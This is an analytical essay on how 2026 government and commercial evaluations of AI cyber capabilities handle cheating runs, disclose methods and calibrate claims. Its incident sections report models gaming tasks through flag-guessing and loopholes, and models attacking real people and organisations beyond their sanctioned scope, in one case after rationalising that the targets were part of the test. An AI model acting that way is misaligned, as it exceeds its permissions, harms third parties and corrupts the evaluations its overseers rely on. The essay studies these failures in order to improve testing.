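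In October 2026 AISI introduced another tool, Transect, which helps evaluators follow a model's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it helped shape Inspect Scout's features. Shared tools make it easier to compare how the two institutes review their runs, but could also lead both to miss the same things.

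### Exclude, fail or rerun?

Once reviewers have found cheating, the evaluator has to decide what to do with the affected runs. For example, a model might succeed in 60 of 100 runs but have cheated in 12 of those 60.

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them in | 60% |
| Exclude them | 55% |
| Mark them as failures | 48% |
| Close the loophole and rerun them | 48–60% |

Excluding runs in which the model cheated amounts to assuming that it would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as in the other runs. That is probably too generous. If models cheat mainly when stuck, excluding these runs removes attempts at the hardest tasks and makes the score too high.

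Marking runs with cheating as failures gives the rate at which the model demonstrably solved the tasks as intended. This is the fairest way to compare models, because breaking the rules no longer raises a model's score. But it can understate ability, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should therefore be reluctant to report 48%.

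Rerunning the tasks with the loophole closed is best, because it measures what the model does without the shortcut. But it takes time, and an institute that has an unreleased model for only four days may not have enough. The evaluator must also decide what to do if the model cheats again. Repeating each task until a run contains no cheating would inflate the score, because it would favour runs in which the model solved the task before it got stuck.

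CAISI recommends discarding affected runs when cheating is rare, and having an AI judge mark them as failures when it is common. This is practical, but switching policies could change the score even if the model behaved exactly the same. In the example, the score would drop by seven points. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting the score under both policies.

The choice also affects other estimates. On CAISI's scale, a fall in success rate from 60% to 48% on typical tasks is about 84 points, or one and a half months of progress at the American frontier's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Time horizons are even more sensitive, since a couple of undetected shortcuts among AISI's six longest tasks could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Cheating can also compromise a whole evaluation, and AISI says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

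Evaluators should treat failed attempts to cheat differently from successful ones. If a model guesses the flag wrong and then solves the puzzle properly, the success is valid. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried guessing flags on Cybench, always without success. Failing every run that included a guess would therefore lower scores for no good reason.

### AISI's open internet connection

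In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from the test environment. The access let them download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It told the models which networks to attack but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Its general security monitoring detected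 the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

So the test design was at fault in several ways, and AISI admits it was too slow to revisit its decision on internet access as models improved. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, quoted in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, said the models went beyond the scope of the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions."

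Better instructions might not have prevented this, because some models acted this way even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

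The incident makes the results of these runs hard to use. A failure in a run with the faulty prompt is poor evidence that the model lacked the skill. The unsanctioned actions failed, so they probably didn't raise any scores, but they used up part of the budget.

The runs also affected one another. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left in public. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of Sol's 35. Much of this difference could come from one agent that made such actions easier for later agents. If the runs had been independent, the counts would be fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour.

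The same problem could affect capability scores. If one run can leave something useful for the next, ten attempts provide less information than ten independent ones, and confidence intervals that assume independence are too narrow. AISI said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. The audit matters for its earlier range results because this kind of test had normally allowed open internet access.

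### Irregular's accidental connection

Irregular meant to isolate its CTF tests and told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one test, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* dates the incident to 29 July, but OpenAI says that is when Irregular notified it, so the fault may be older.

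A run against the wrong target doesn't measure performance on the task. If the model never returns to the simulated system, the scoring program will probably record a failure, although the model may have used the skill that the task was meant to test. Runs in the same environment that never reached a real target may also be affected, because the models could have looked up answers. That risk is greatest for public puzzles and small for private ones. Irregular said that other companies' models had also been involved in incidents in the same environment.

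Such faults can go unnoticed for months. Chaos Labs' *Capture the Flag* reports that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access and initially found three incidents, the earliest from April, three months before the review. Only cases in which a model reached an outside organisation were counted, so the low rate doesn't show how often models used the internet to find answers, which could also have raised their scores.

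### What safer tests cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. In August, it said that staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and that it would add checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. In October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments.

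Testers will probably still need containment. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

Restricting internet access makes a test less realistic, because real attackers have it. How much this matters depends on what models need the internet for. In CAISI's evaluations, models most often used it to install software. On cyber tasks, they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI now allows software installation and access to a list of approved websites on cyber tasks, which should preserve most of these uses while blocking most walkthroughs.

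It is less clear that evaluators should block published information about known flaws. CAISI's rules for CVE-Bench forbid models from looking up exploit code, although a criminal attacking the same software could search for it. The rule makes sense if the goal is to measure whether a model can develop an exploit, but it makes the test too hard if the goal is to estimate how easily someone could attack an unpatched server with the model's help. Evaluators could run such tasks with and without this rule and report the two success rates separately.

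Live monitoring can also stop legitimate runs. If a monitor wrongly stopped a model once in every 10,000 actions, it would almost never affect a run of 20 actions, but it would end about 18% of 2,000-action runs early. False alarms would therefore lower scores most on long cyber ranges, unless evaluators review each stop and let the model continue if it did nothing wrong.

The new conditions also mean that new results can't be compared directly with older ones. AISI's spring results on The Last Ones predate the changes, while its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy came after them. If a new model now did worse on The Last Ones than Mythos Preview did in May, the cause could be the model itself, the lack of open internet access or a monitor that ended some runs. Comparisons within one range are more reliable if all the models ran under the same rules.

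AISI could measure the effect of the new rules by testing the same model under both the old and new rules, simulating the old internet access so that the model couldn't reach real systems. If the new rules cut Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones from 60% to 30%, AISI would need about 42 attempts under each set of rules to have a good chance of detecting the change. At roughly $400 an attempt, the experiment would cost about $34,000.

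## What does a report have to disclose for outsiders to judge it?

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. A few weeks later, AISI's report on GPT-5.5 gave Mythos Preview a score of 68.6%. Even this small difference can change a ranking. A new model that scored 71% would rank below Mythos Preview by the first figure and above it by the second.

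How readers should interpret the lower figure depends on how AISI arrived at it. If AISI ran the tasks again and the model scored lower by chance, the best estimate is the average of the two figures. If it tested a newer checkpoint, both figures are right, but for different versions. If it repaired faulty tasks, or counted runs with cheating as failures, readers should use the later figure.

The April post doesn't contain enough information to tell these cases apart. AISI states there that each model had an average of five runs per expert-level task, with up to 50 million tokens, but not how many such tasks there were. The scores narrow the possibilities a little. If every task was run exactly five times, the only task counts up to 27 that can produce a score of 68.6% are 7, 14 and 21, and 7 tasks can't produce 73%. So if AISI used the same tasks both times, and no more than 27 of them, Mythos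 Preview had either three fewer successes out of 70 runs or five fewer out of 105 the second time. Chance could easily produce a change of that size. The later score can't come from only the eight expert-level tasks in AISI's July comparison of open and closed models, because no number of successes in 40 runs gives 68.6%.

Readers shouldn't have to piece this together themselves. A table with one row per task, showing its difficulty level and the number of successes on each date, would have given them most of this information. The table could have identified tasks by number instead of name.

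### What the official guidance asks for

Official guidance on reporting is new and not binding. NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

According to Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers support all this but also want reports to show how much a model's results vary from run to run.

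A table of successes per task matters for cyber evaluations because it can distinguish models that have the same average score. A model that scores 73% may always solve about three-quarters of the tasks and never solve the rest, or it may have a 73% chance of solving any task on each attempt. An attacker who can try again gets much more from the second model, which would fail five times in a row on a given task only about once in 700.

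The second source of guidance is NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the consensus the network published in February. Members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results, describe each evaluation separately and include estimates of uncertainty. They also agreed that evaluators should make the main findings clear to non-specialists without leaving out the technical detail.

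The network followed this in July with a longer document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs and record the exact model version, the provider, the version of the test code, the prompts and the scoring settings. They should also document whether safeguards were on and why, how many attempts the model had, and how they combined the attempts into a score. But much of this advice covers what evaluators should record rather than what they should publish, so an institute could follow it closely and still issue a report that outsiders can't check.

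The bigger problem is that NAAIMES leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model acts through tools over many steps, and nearly all current cyber capability evaluations are agentic. NAAIMES notes that many of its practices apply to them too, but it doesn't cover in any depth the design of scaffolds or isolated test environments, where many of the problems with cyber tests have arisen. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

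Some of the advice is also hard to follow with a small set of difficult tasks. NAAIMES suggests as a starting point that evaluators tune prompts on 70–80% of the tasks and keep the other 20–30% for the final test, so that they don't tune on the tasks they score. For a suite of 96 tasks, that would leave 19 to 29 for the final test. If a fifth of those were at expert level, the expert-level score would depend on about five tasks. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator could reasonably tune on a separate public benchmark instead. Either way, the report should state whether anyone adjusted the setup after seeing results on the scored tasks.

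The network describes preregistration as best practice, by which it means that evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. A dated plan would show whether the evaluator chose its exclusions and pass marks before or after seeing the results. Preregistration also suits an institute that has only a few days with an unreleased model, since most of the writing would already be done.

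Members have not agreed on what evaluators should share or how flexible a standard report template should be. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian AI Safety Institute paper published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes transparency as the default. At a minimum, evaluators would state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. ISED also warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming. That concern is fair for long checklists, but a short fixed list of facts, such as the number of tasks, attempts and excluded runs, leaves little to game.

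*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, includes voluntary advice on telling affected parties, the government and the public when a model acts outside its instructions during a test. It carries the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which NIST was using by October 2026 and which is apparently a new name for CAISI. In November the centre asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

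### Three reports against the list

The table applies these requirements to the cyber capability results in three publications from 2026: AISI's post on Mythos Preview, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

| What a reader needs | AISI, Mythos Preview | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Irregular, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name only | Name and the compressed version tested | Name only |
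| Safeguards | Not stated | Filters off for closed models, refusal training left in | Not stated |
| Tasks | Range described, number of CTF tasks missing | Public benchmarks with 285 puzzles and 41 flaws | 226, 10 and 22 tasks, no totals per difficulty band |
| Attempts | Average of 5 per CTF task, 10 on the range | Not stated | Not stated |
| Budget | 2.5, 50 or 100 million tokens | 1 million weighted tokens or 300 messages | Not stated |
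| Scaffold | Not stated | Named and public | Not stated |
| Human baseline | Skill levels, estimate of 20 hours for the range | None | None, only predicted difficulty |
| Scoring | Average success, average steps | Share of puzzles or milestones | Average success, or tasks solved |
| Excluded runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | Spread of runs, for the range only | Standard errors | None |
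| Terms of access | Not stated | Open weights downloaded, terms for closed models not stated | "Worked with OpenAI", terms not stated |

Some of the missing details appear elsewhere, such as in AISI's paper on its ranges or Irregular's description of FrontierCyber, but readers can't assume that later tests used the same settings. None of the three evaluators states in these publications whether it excluded any runs, although how an evaluator handles runs with cheating can change a score by several points.

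CAISI discloses the most, enough for outsiders to make real checks. It doesn't state how many attempts each model had, but readers can largely work this out from the standard errors. For a score p based on n independent results, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% with a standard error of 2.9 points, which is what 112 successes in 285 single attempts would give. The figures for the other three models with published errors fit this pattern, so CAISI probably gave each model one attempt per puzzle.

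The same check on ExploitBench suggests that CAISI treated related results as independent. The benchmark has 16 milestones for each of its 41 flaws, so one run produces 656 results. CAISI reports standard errors of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2 and 1.1 for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All four match the formula for 1,968 independent results, the number three runs would produce. But the 16 milestones for one flaw are related, because a model that never reaches the faulty code will usually miss the later ones too.

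If this is how CAISI calculated the errors, they understate the uncertainty about how the models would do on other flaws. Suppose the share of milestones a model reaches has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across flaws. With 41 flaws, the standard error would be about 3 points, roughly three times what CAISI published. An error that large would also make it less surprising that GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% in the joint report with AISI two weeks later. CAISI could apply NIST AI 800-3, its own published framework for quantifying uncertainty more precisely, and state the formula it used.

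CAISI's report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so either the date is wrong or CAISI revised the text without noting it. Any change may be trivial, but if someone cites the report, a reader can't tell whether the cited figures are from the original. A version number and a short list of changes would solve this, and the network already recommends version numbers for test code.

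Outsiders can check less of Irregular's assessment. It gives success rates for each difficulty band of FrontierCyber but not the number of challenges in each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, and its highest rate in any band was 17%. If these rates are shares of challenges solved, the three lower bands contain at least 195 challenges, which leaves at most 31 for the Elite band. Even if GPT-6 Astra failed all 31, its true success rate on such challenges could be as high as 11%. Irregular also reports that Astra's successful runs were "substantially less expensive" than Sol's, but gives no cost figures.

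### What should evaluators keep back?

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some information. Irregular leaves out the technical details of the flaws Astra discovered because other people's systems may still contain those flaws. Publishing the details before the makers release patches could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to help prevent.

While Irregular withholds details of the flaws, outsiders can't confirm that they are new or as serious as Irregular reports. But after the makers have patched their products, Irregular could identify the flaws and let other researchers examine them. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its findings at the start, which would reveal nothing about the flaws but would later prove that Irregular had not altered its account.

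The risk that developers will train their models on published tasks is a reason to keep tasks secret for longer. ISED argues that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of them, since developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. This protects the test but, as with CAISI's private PortBench, prevents outsiders from finding broken tasks, wrong difficulty labels or loopholes.

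Evaluators can reduce the loss without publishing the tasks. ISED suggests that they describe how they made and validated a data set, and perhaps include invented examples. They could also let a few outside researchers inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. AISI could publish old tasks that every new model solves, but it still uses many of them to compare models over time, and publishing them would damage that comparison.

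Protecting developers' confidential information is a weaker reason to withhold details. A company may not want to reveal how an unreleased checkpoint differs from the final model, or to publish the model's full reasoning, which competitors could use for training. Evaluators often have to accept such conditions to get access. But secrecy about a checkpoint usually matters much less once the model is released, and the evaluator could then add the missing details to its report. ISED's examples of what to withhold include dangerous data, attack methods and test sets, but not commercial secrets.

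These reasons explain few of the gaps in the table. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a model had five attempts or that an evaluator excluded three runs. AISI evidently didn't consider the number of tasks sensitive, since in July it published how many of the 70 tasks in its comparison were at each difficulty level. The gaps may exist simply because a blog post for a wide audience has little room for such details, which could go in an appendix.

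For details too dangerous to publish, ISED proposes sharing different amounts with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments or independent overseers, and with the developer. This is sensible, but if only other members of the network see the withheld evidence, the public has to rely on institutes that work together closely. A reviewer with no stake in the result would be a stronger check.

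### Who can influence the report?

ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, because even a complete account of the method doesn't show whether anyone had an interest in the result. A useful disclosure for a cyber evaluation would cover access, payment and control over the report's text.

Because developers give access to unreleased models voluntarily, a company that dislikes one report can offer less time or fewer permissions for the next model. An institute that wants to keep testing new models early therefore has a reason to avoid annoying the company. This pressure is more likely to affect the institute's wording and choice of topics than its numbers. Readers can judge the pressure better if the evaluator discloses how long it had the model and what the company refused to provide.

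Payment creates a similar pressure on a commercial evaluator. In its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security" but doesn't state whether OpenAI paid for the work or read the assessment before publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether Irregular had complete freedom.

A developer might prefer a low score, which makes a model look safer to release, or a high one, which shows that the model is powerful, attracts attention and can justify giving it only to selected customers. Readers therefore can't assume that a paid evaluator will understate danger, or that an alarming result must be honest because it goes against the client's interest.

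Evaluators can have good reasons to show a developer the draft, since the company may spot a wrong setting or a sentence that would help attackers. Letting the company approve the conclusions or stop publication is very different. A report should state which of these rights the developer had and whether the evaluator changed anything as a result. ISED doesn't mention such rights in its section on conflicts of interest, and none of the three reports addresses them.

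Letting developers block publication could mislead readers even if every published number were correct. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models and finds worrying results for five, and the developers block three of those five reports. Readers would see seven reports, two of them worrying, and conclude that the problem affects 29% of models instead of 50%.

Open-weight models avoid some of these pressures. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and needed nothing from Z.ai. But it also tested three American models with their filters switched off, and ordinary users can't get those versions, so the comparison still depended on American developers' cooperation. CAISI also has a national interest in the result, even when it can download the model. NIST, its parent agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would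 use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. That interest doesn't mean CAISI's figures are wrong, but it is a reason to value the named benchmarks, public scaffold and standard errors in its appendices, which let people who don't share the interest repeat much of the work.

Evaluators could also help outsiders notice when a report is blocked or abandoned. Medical researchers register trials before starting them, so that others can tell when results never appear. An institute could publish a short notice when it starts testing a model or, if the model's existence is still secret, when the company releases the model. If no report followed, outsiders would at least know to ask why.

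## Do the published conclusions go further than the tests?

An evaluator can publish every setting and every run and still claim more than its test showed, or less. A calibrated claim is one whose wording is as strong as its evidence allows and no stronger. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest published cyber range, in all 12 of its runs. Someone could describe that finding in any of these ways:

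- **Too strong:** GPT-6.2 Astra can break into any well-protected company.
- **Too weak:** GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulation, so we have learned nothing about real networks.
- **Fitting:** With its safeguards off and a head start inside the network, GPT-6.2 Astra can usually take control of a small, hardened network that nobody is monitoring.

The strong version extends one result to every company and drops all the conditions. The weak version leaves out that the range runs real Windows systems with real protections, so at least some of the skills the model showed would work elsewhere. In the version that fits the evidence, "usually" is safer than "always", because 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

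### A network built to be hard

AISI built the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed parts, for the company's corporate, management and research systems. The protections include a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines (endpoint protection).

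The stated aim of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is to test whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a network where nobody has planted one, unlike in AISI's earlier ranges.

Each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but the model had no login and no internet access. AISI gave it only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To succeed, the model had to obtain one particular administrator credential. That is a narrow goal, since the model didn't have to find valuable data, remain in the network or damage anything.

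| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Excluding that run is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would make little difference, because 11 successes in 12 would still put the true success rate above 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost well under half as much, but the results don't show that it succeeds more often.

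Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the $50 run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, was GPT-6.2 Astra's best. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. A human expert at the usual rates would still have to finish in under an hour and a half to cost less than the median run.

### AISI's conclusions, one at a time

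| AISI's conclusion | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| The models can compromise a more secure network without human help | Yes |
| They found routes that AISI had not planted | Yes |
| They did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before | Yes, but this may not be a new ability |
| Cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April | Yes, but the test can't show by how much |
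| The results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating | Yes, with a gap at the start of the attack |
| The results are "a floor, not a ceiling" | Only for networks set up like this one |
| There is no evidence that the acceleration is slowing | The test can't show this either way |

AISI observed the first two directly, in 23 successful runs. "More secure" is also well chosen, because it compares Zero Energy with The Last Ones and doesn't imply that the network was as secure as it could be.

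The research finding is harder to interpret. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It takes this as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. But AISI's earlier ranges had planted routes, so a model could succeed there with known techniques and had little need for research. An older model might have behaved the same way on a network like Zero Energy. AISI could check this in the records of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. The behaviour is probably new if Sol never tried such experiments, but only the success is new if Sol tried them and failed.

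To support the claim of a rapid advance, AISI compares Zero Energy with The Last Ones, which no model had completed before April. Thesis9 reports that AISI cannot quantify precisely how much harder Zero Energy is. Comparing Sol with the two Astra models gives better evidence, because all three came from the same developer and ran on the same network. Sol came out in July, so the ability to solve this range appeared within a few months. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks.

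A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in two ways, and AISI's results are relevant to the one that requires it to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal. The models clearly worked from a high-level goal. Whether their strategies were novel depends on AISI's judgment of the models' research. The results match "end-to-end" least well, because a mistake in the range let the models skip the beginning of the attack. AISI also tested only one hardened target, while the definition uses the plural. The results therefore justify the word "support" but not "prove".

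OpenAI's wording has become firmer. When GPT-6 Astra was still upcoming, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. In its system card of 17 November, OpenAI states that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, meet the Critical threshold. The weaker statement was enough for deciding on safeguards, because a company that waited for proof might release a dangerous model before finding it.

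The phrase "a floor, not a ceiling" needs a qualification. AISI is right that better software, a bigger budget or a human operator could improve the results. But the success rate on this range is already 12 out of 12, so any improvement would have to be in speed, in cost or on harder targets. The result is also not a floor for other networks, because a model that always succeeds on this range might often fail on a network with defenders.

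Thesis9 also reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. Results from a range that AISI has used only once can't show a trend, and a jump from 0% to 100% success shows only that the models passed some level of difficulty between July and the autumn. Evidence about acceleration has to come from repeated measurements on the same tasks, such as time horizons.

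### Which caveats could overturn the result?

Most news coverage reduced the result to something like "AI can break into a hardened company network without human help." Some of AISI's caveats suggest that a word in that sentence may be wrong, and others limit where the claim applies.

The configuration mistake is the most serious threat to the published conclusions. AISI meant the models to get past the machines at the edge of the network before they could reach the protected systems inside, but an error in the router's settings let them reach some of those systems from the start. They still had no login, but AISI acknowledges that they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test therefore shows that the models can take over the network once they have some internal access, but not that they can break in from outside.

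AISI set out to test a hardened network, but when a model succeeds by finding and using a configuration mistake, its success is evidence about networks with such mistakes. Real networks do contain them, and an attacker would use them too.

More runs on a corrected network would show how much the mistake mattered. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the median price. If the true success rate fell to 50%, they would have about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from the original 12 successes. AISI plans to test the two questions separately in the next version of the range, starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold.

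Two further caveats apply to the word "hardened". AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, so turning it off could matter a great deal when the goal is to obtain a credential. The machines also lacked security updates from September onwards, so they were at least ten weeks behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

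Neither caveat necessarily changes the result. If the models took several different routes, one missing protection is unlikely to explain every success. AISI could count how many of the 23 successful runs depended on something that Credential Guard or a later update would have blocked. If only a few did, "hardened" would be a fair description, but if all of them did, the finding would be about an incompletely protected network. Many real companies are also months behind on updates, so the old software makes the range less secure but not unrealistic.

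The lack of defenders on the range limits how far the result applies to a real company. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and no human or AI responded to alerts. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a good team plenty of time to notice. But if an attacker started at 6 p.m. on a Friday, half of all runs would finish by about 9:30 on Saturday morning, when many companies have nobody watching. GPT-6 Astra's weak results on Irregular's evasion tasks are a reason not to assume it would go unnoticed.

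In April, AISI said that its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has protection on its machines but no people or software that respond to an attack in progress. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model could succeed while a good security team was responding, which is what matters most to a company that has one.

AISI got its result with safeguards disabled, which limits who could repeat it. In OpenAI's misuse tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a long attack would require the model to keep cooperating for hours while OpenAI monitored the account. An ordinary user therefore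 probably couldn't reproduce AISI's result. The barrier is lower for security professionals approved through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, who can use a version that refuses less. It will also matter less once open-weight models reach the same level.

The network's unusual design could have helped or hindered the models. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud systems, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in real companies. This gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services and that a network run entirely on a company's own premises "is unusual today". These differences are a good reason not to apply the 12 out of 12 result to other companies, but they don't suggest that the models would do worse there.

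None of these caveats explains why Sol failed and both Astra models succeeded. Like the Astra models, Sol ran without safeguards on a network without defenders. So the evidence that OpenAI's newer models are much better at this kind of attack is stronger than the evidence about how safe any real network is.

### How officials and journalists put it

AISI wrote in its summary that the models "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help", and mentioned the disabled safeguards in the paragraph before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, was less measured, writing on X that the models "blew through" the new evaluations. That is a fair description of how often they succeeded, but it also suggests they were fast, and the runs had median times of 15 and 43 hours.

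The NCSC went further. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies. It also put "a major step change" in its title and wrote below it that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A test on one small network without cloud systems can't show that the risk has changed for all organisations. The NCSC is also not an entirely independent judge of the range, because it helped review the design.

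But the NCSC was giving advice, and advice can reasonably go further than a test report. An organisation doesn't need proof before it takes a cheap precaution. If faster patching costs £20,000 and would prevent a loss of £1 million, it is worth the money if the chance of that loss is above 2%. The NCSC can also draw on evidence from real incidents, which AISI's test doesn't provide.

"All organisations" is still too broad, because the result matters much more to some than to others. A company with weak defences learned little from Zero Energy, since AISI had already reported in April that a model could take over a network like its own. The result is new mainly for organisations that had followed good practice and thought this would be enough. A week earlier, as Martin reported, the NCSC had said of real AI-assisted attacks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Both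 statements can be true, since one is about a test of an unreleased model and the other is about criminals using cheap open models. But a reader who saw only the December post could easily think that attackers were already using abilities like Astra's.

Journalists mostly chose the most striking number. Constantin and Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, both put "five hours" in the headline. That was the fastest of 12 runs, which is a poor measure of a model because the fastest time tends to fall as an evaluator does more runs. A headline based on the median would have used "15 hours". Constantin gives the median times and the main caveats further down, so the article is much better calibrated than its headline.

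The headline of Kovacs (2026), *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, avoids the problem because AISI did observe the two Astra models succeed the first time the range was used. But the headline leaves out Sol, which failed.

Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, as if the model had done the same work about 700 times faster. Thesis9 explains that this compares building a test with passing it. To compare people with models, AISI would have to time human experts attacking the same network.

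Several accounts, including those by Constantin and Thesis9, also used "broke into", the phrase that the configuration mistake undermines most. "Took over" would have been accurate and just as short. Thesis9 does mention the head start in its opening paragraph.

### The April claim about weakly defended networks

AISI worded its April finding on Claude Mythos Preview even more carefully. After the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI concluded that it was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network.

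Nearly every part of that sentence matches the test. Three successes are enough to call the model "capable", though not "reliable". The network was small and weakly defended, and the model began inside it. AISI did generalise from one simulated network to "systems" in the plural, but this is a modest step because networks with few defences tend to have similar faults. Testing on a second range with a different layout would have given the generalisation more support.

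AISI was less careful later in the same post. In its advice to organisations, it wrote that its testing shows that the model "can exploit systems with weak security posture", without mentioning the small size of the network or the need for prior access. Calibrated claims often become overstated in this way, when an evaluator states the conditions once and then omits them from its advice, the part most readers will act on.

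The claim about stronger targets has the opposite fault. AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. That phrase usually implies some idea of the answer, but AISI's ranges had no defenders or defensive tools, so they provided hardly any evidence on the question. "We did not test this" would have been clearer and less likely to make readers think the model had probably failed.

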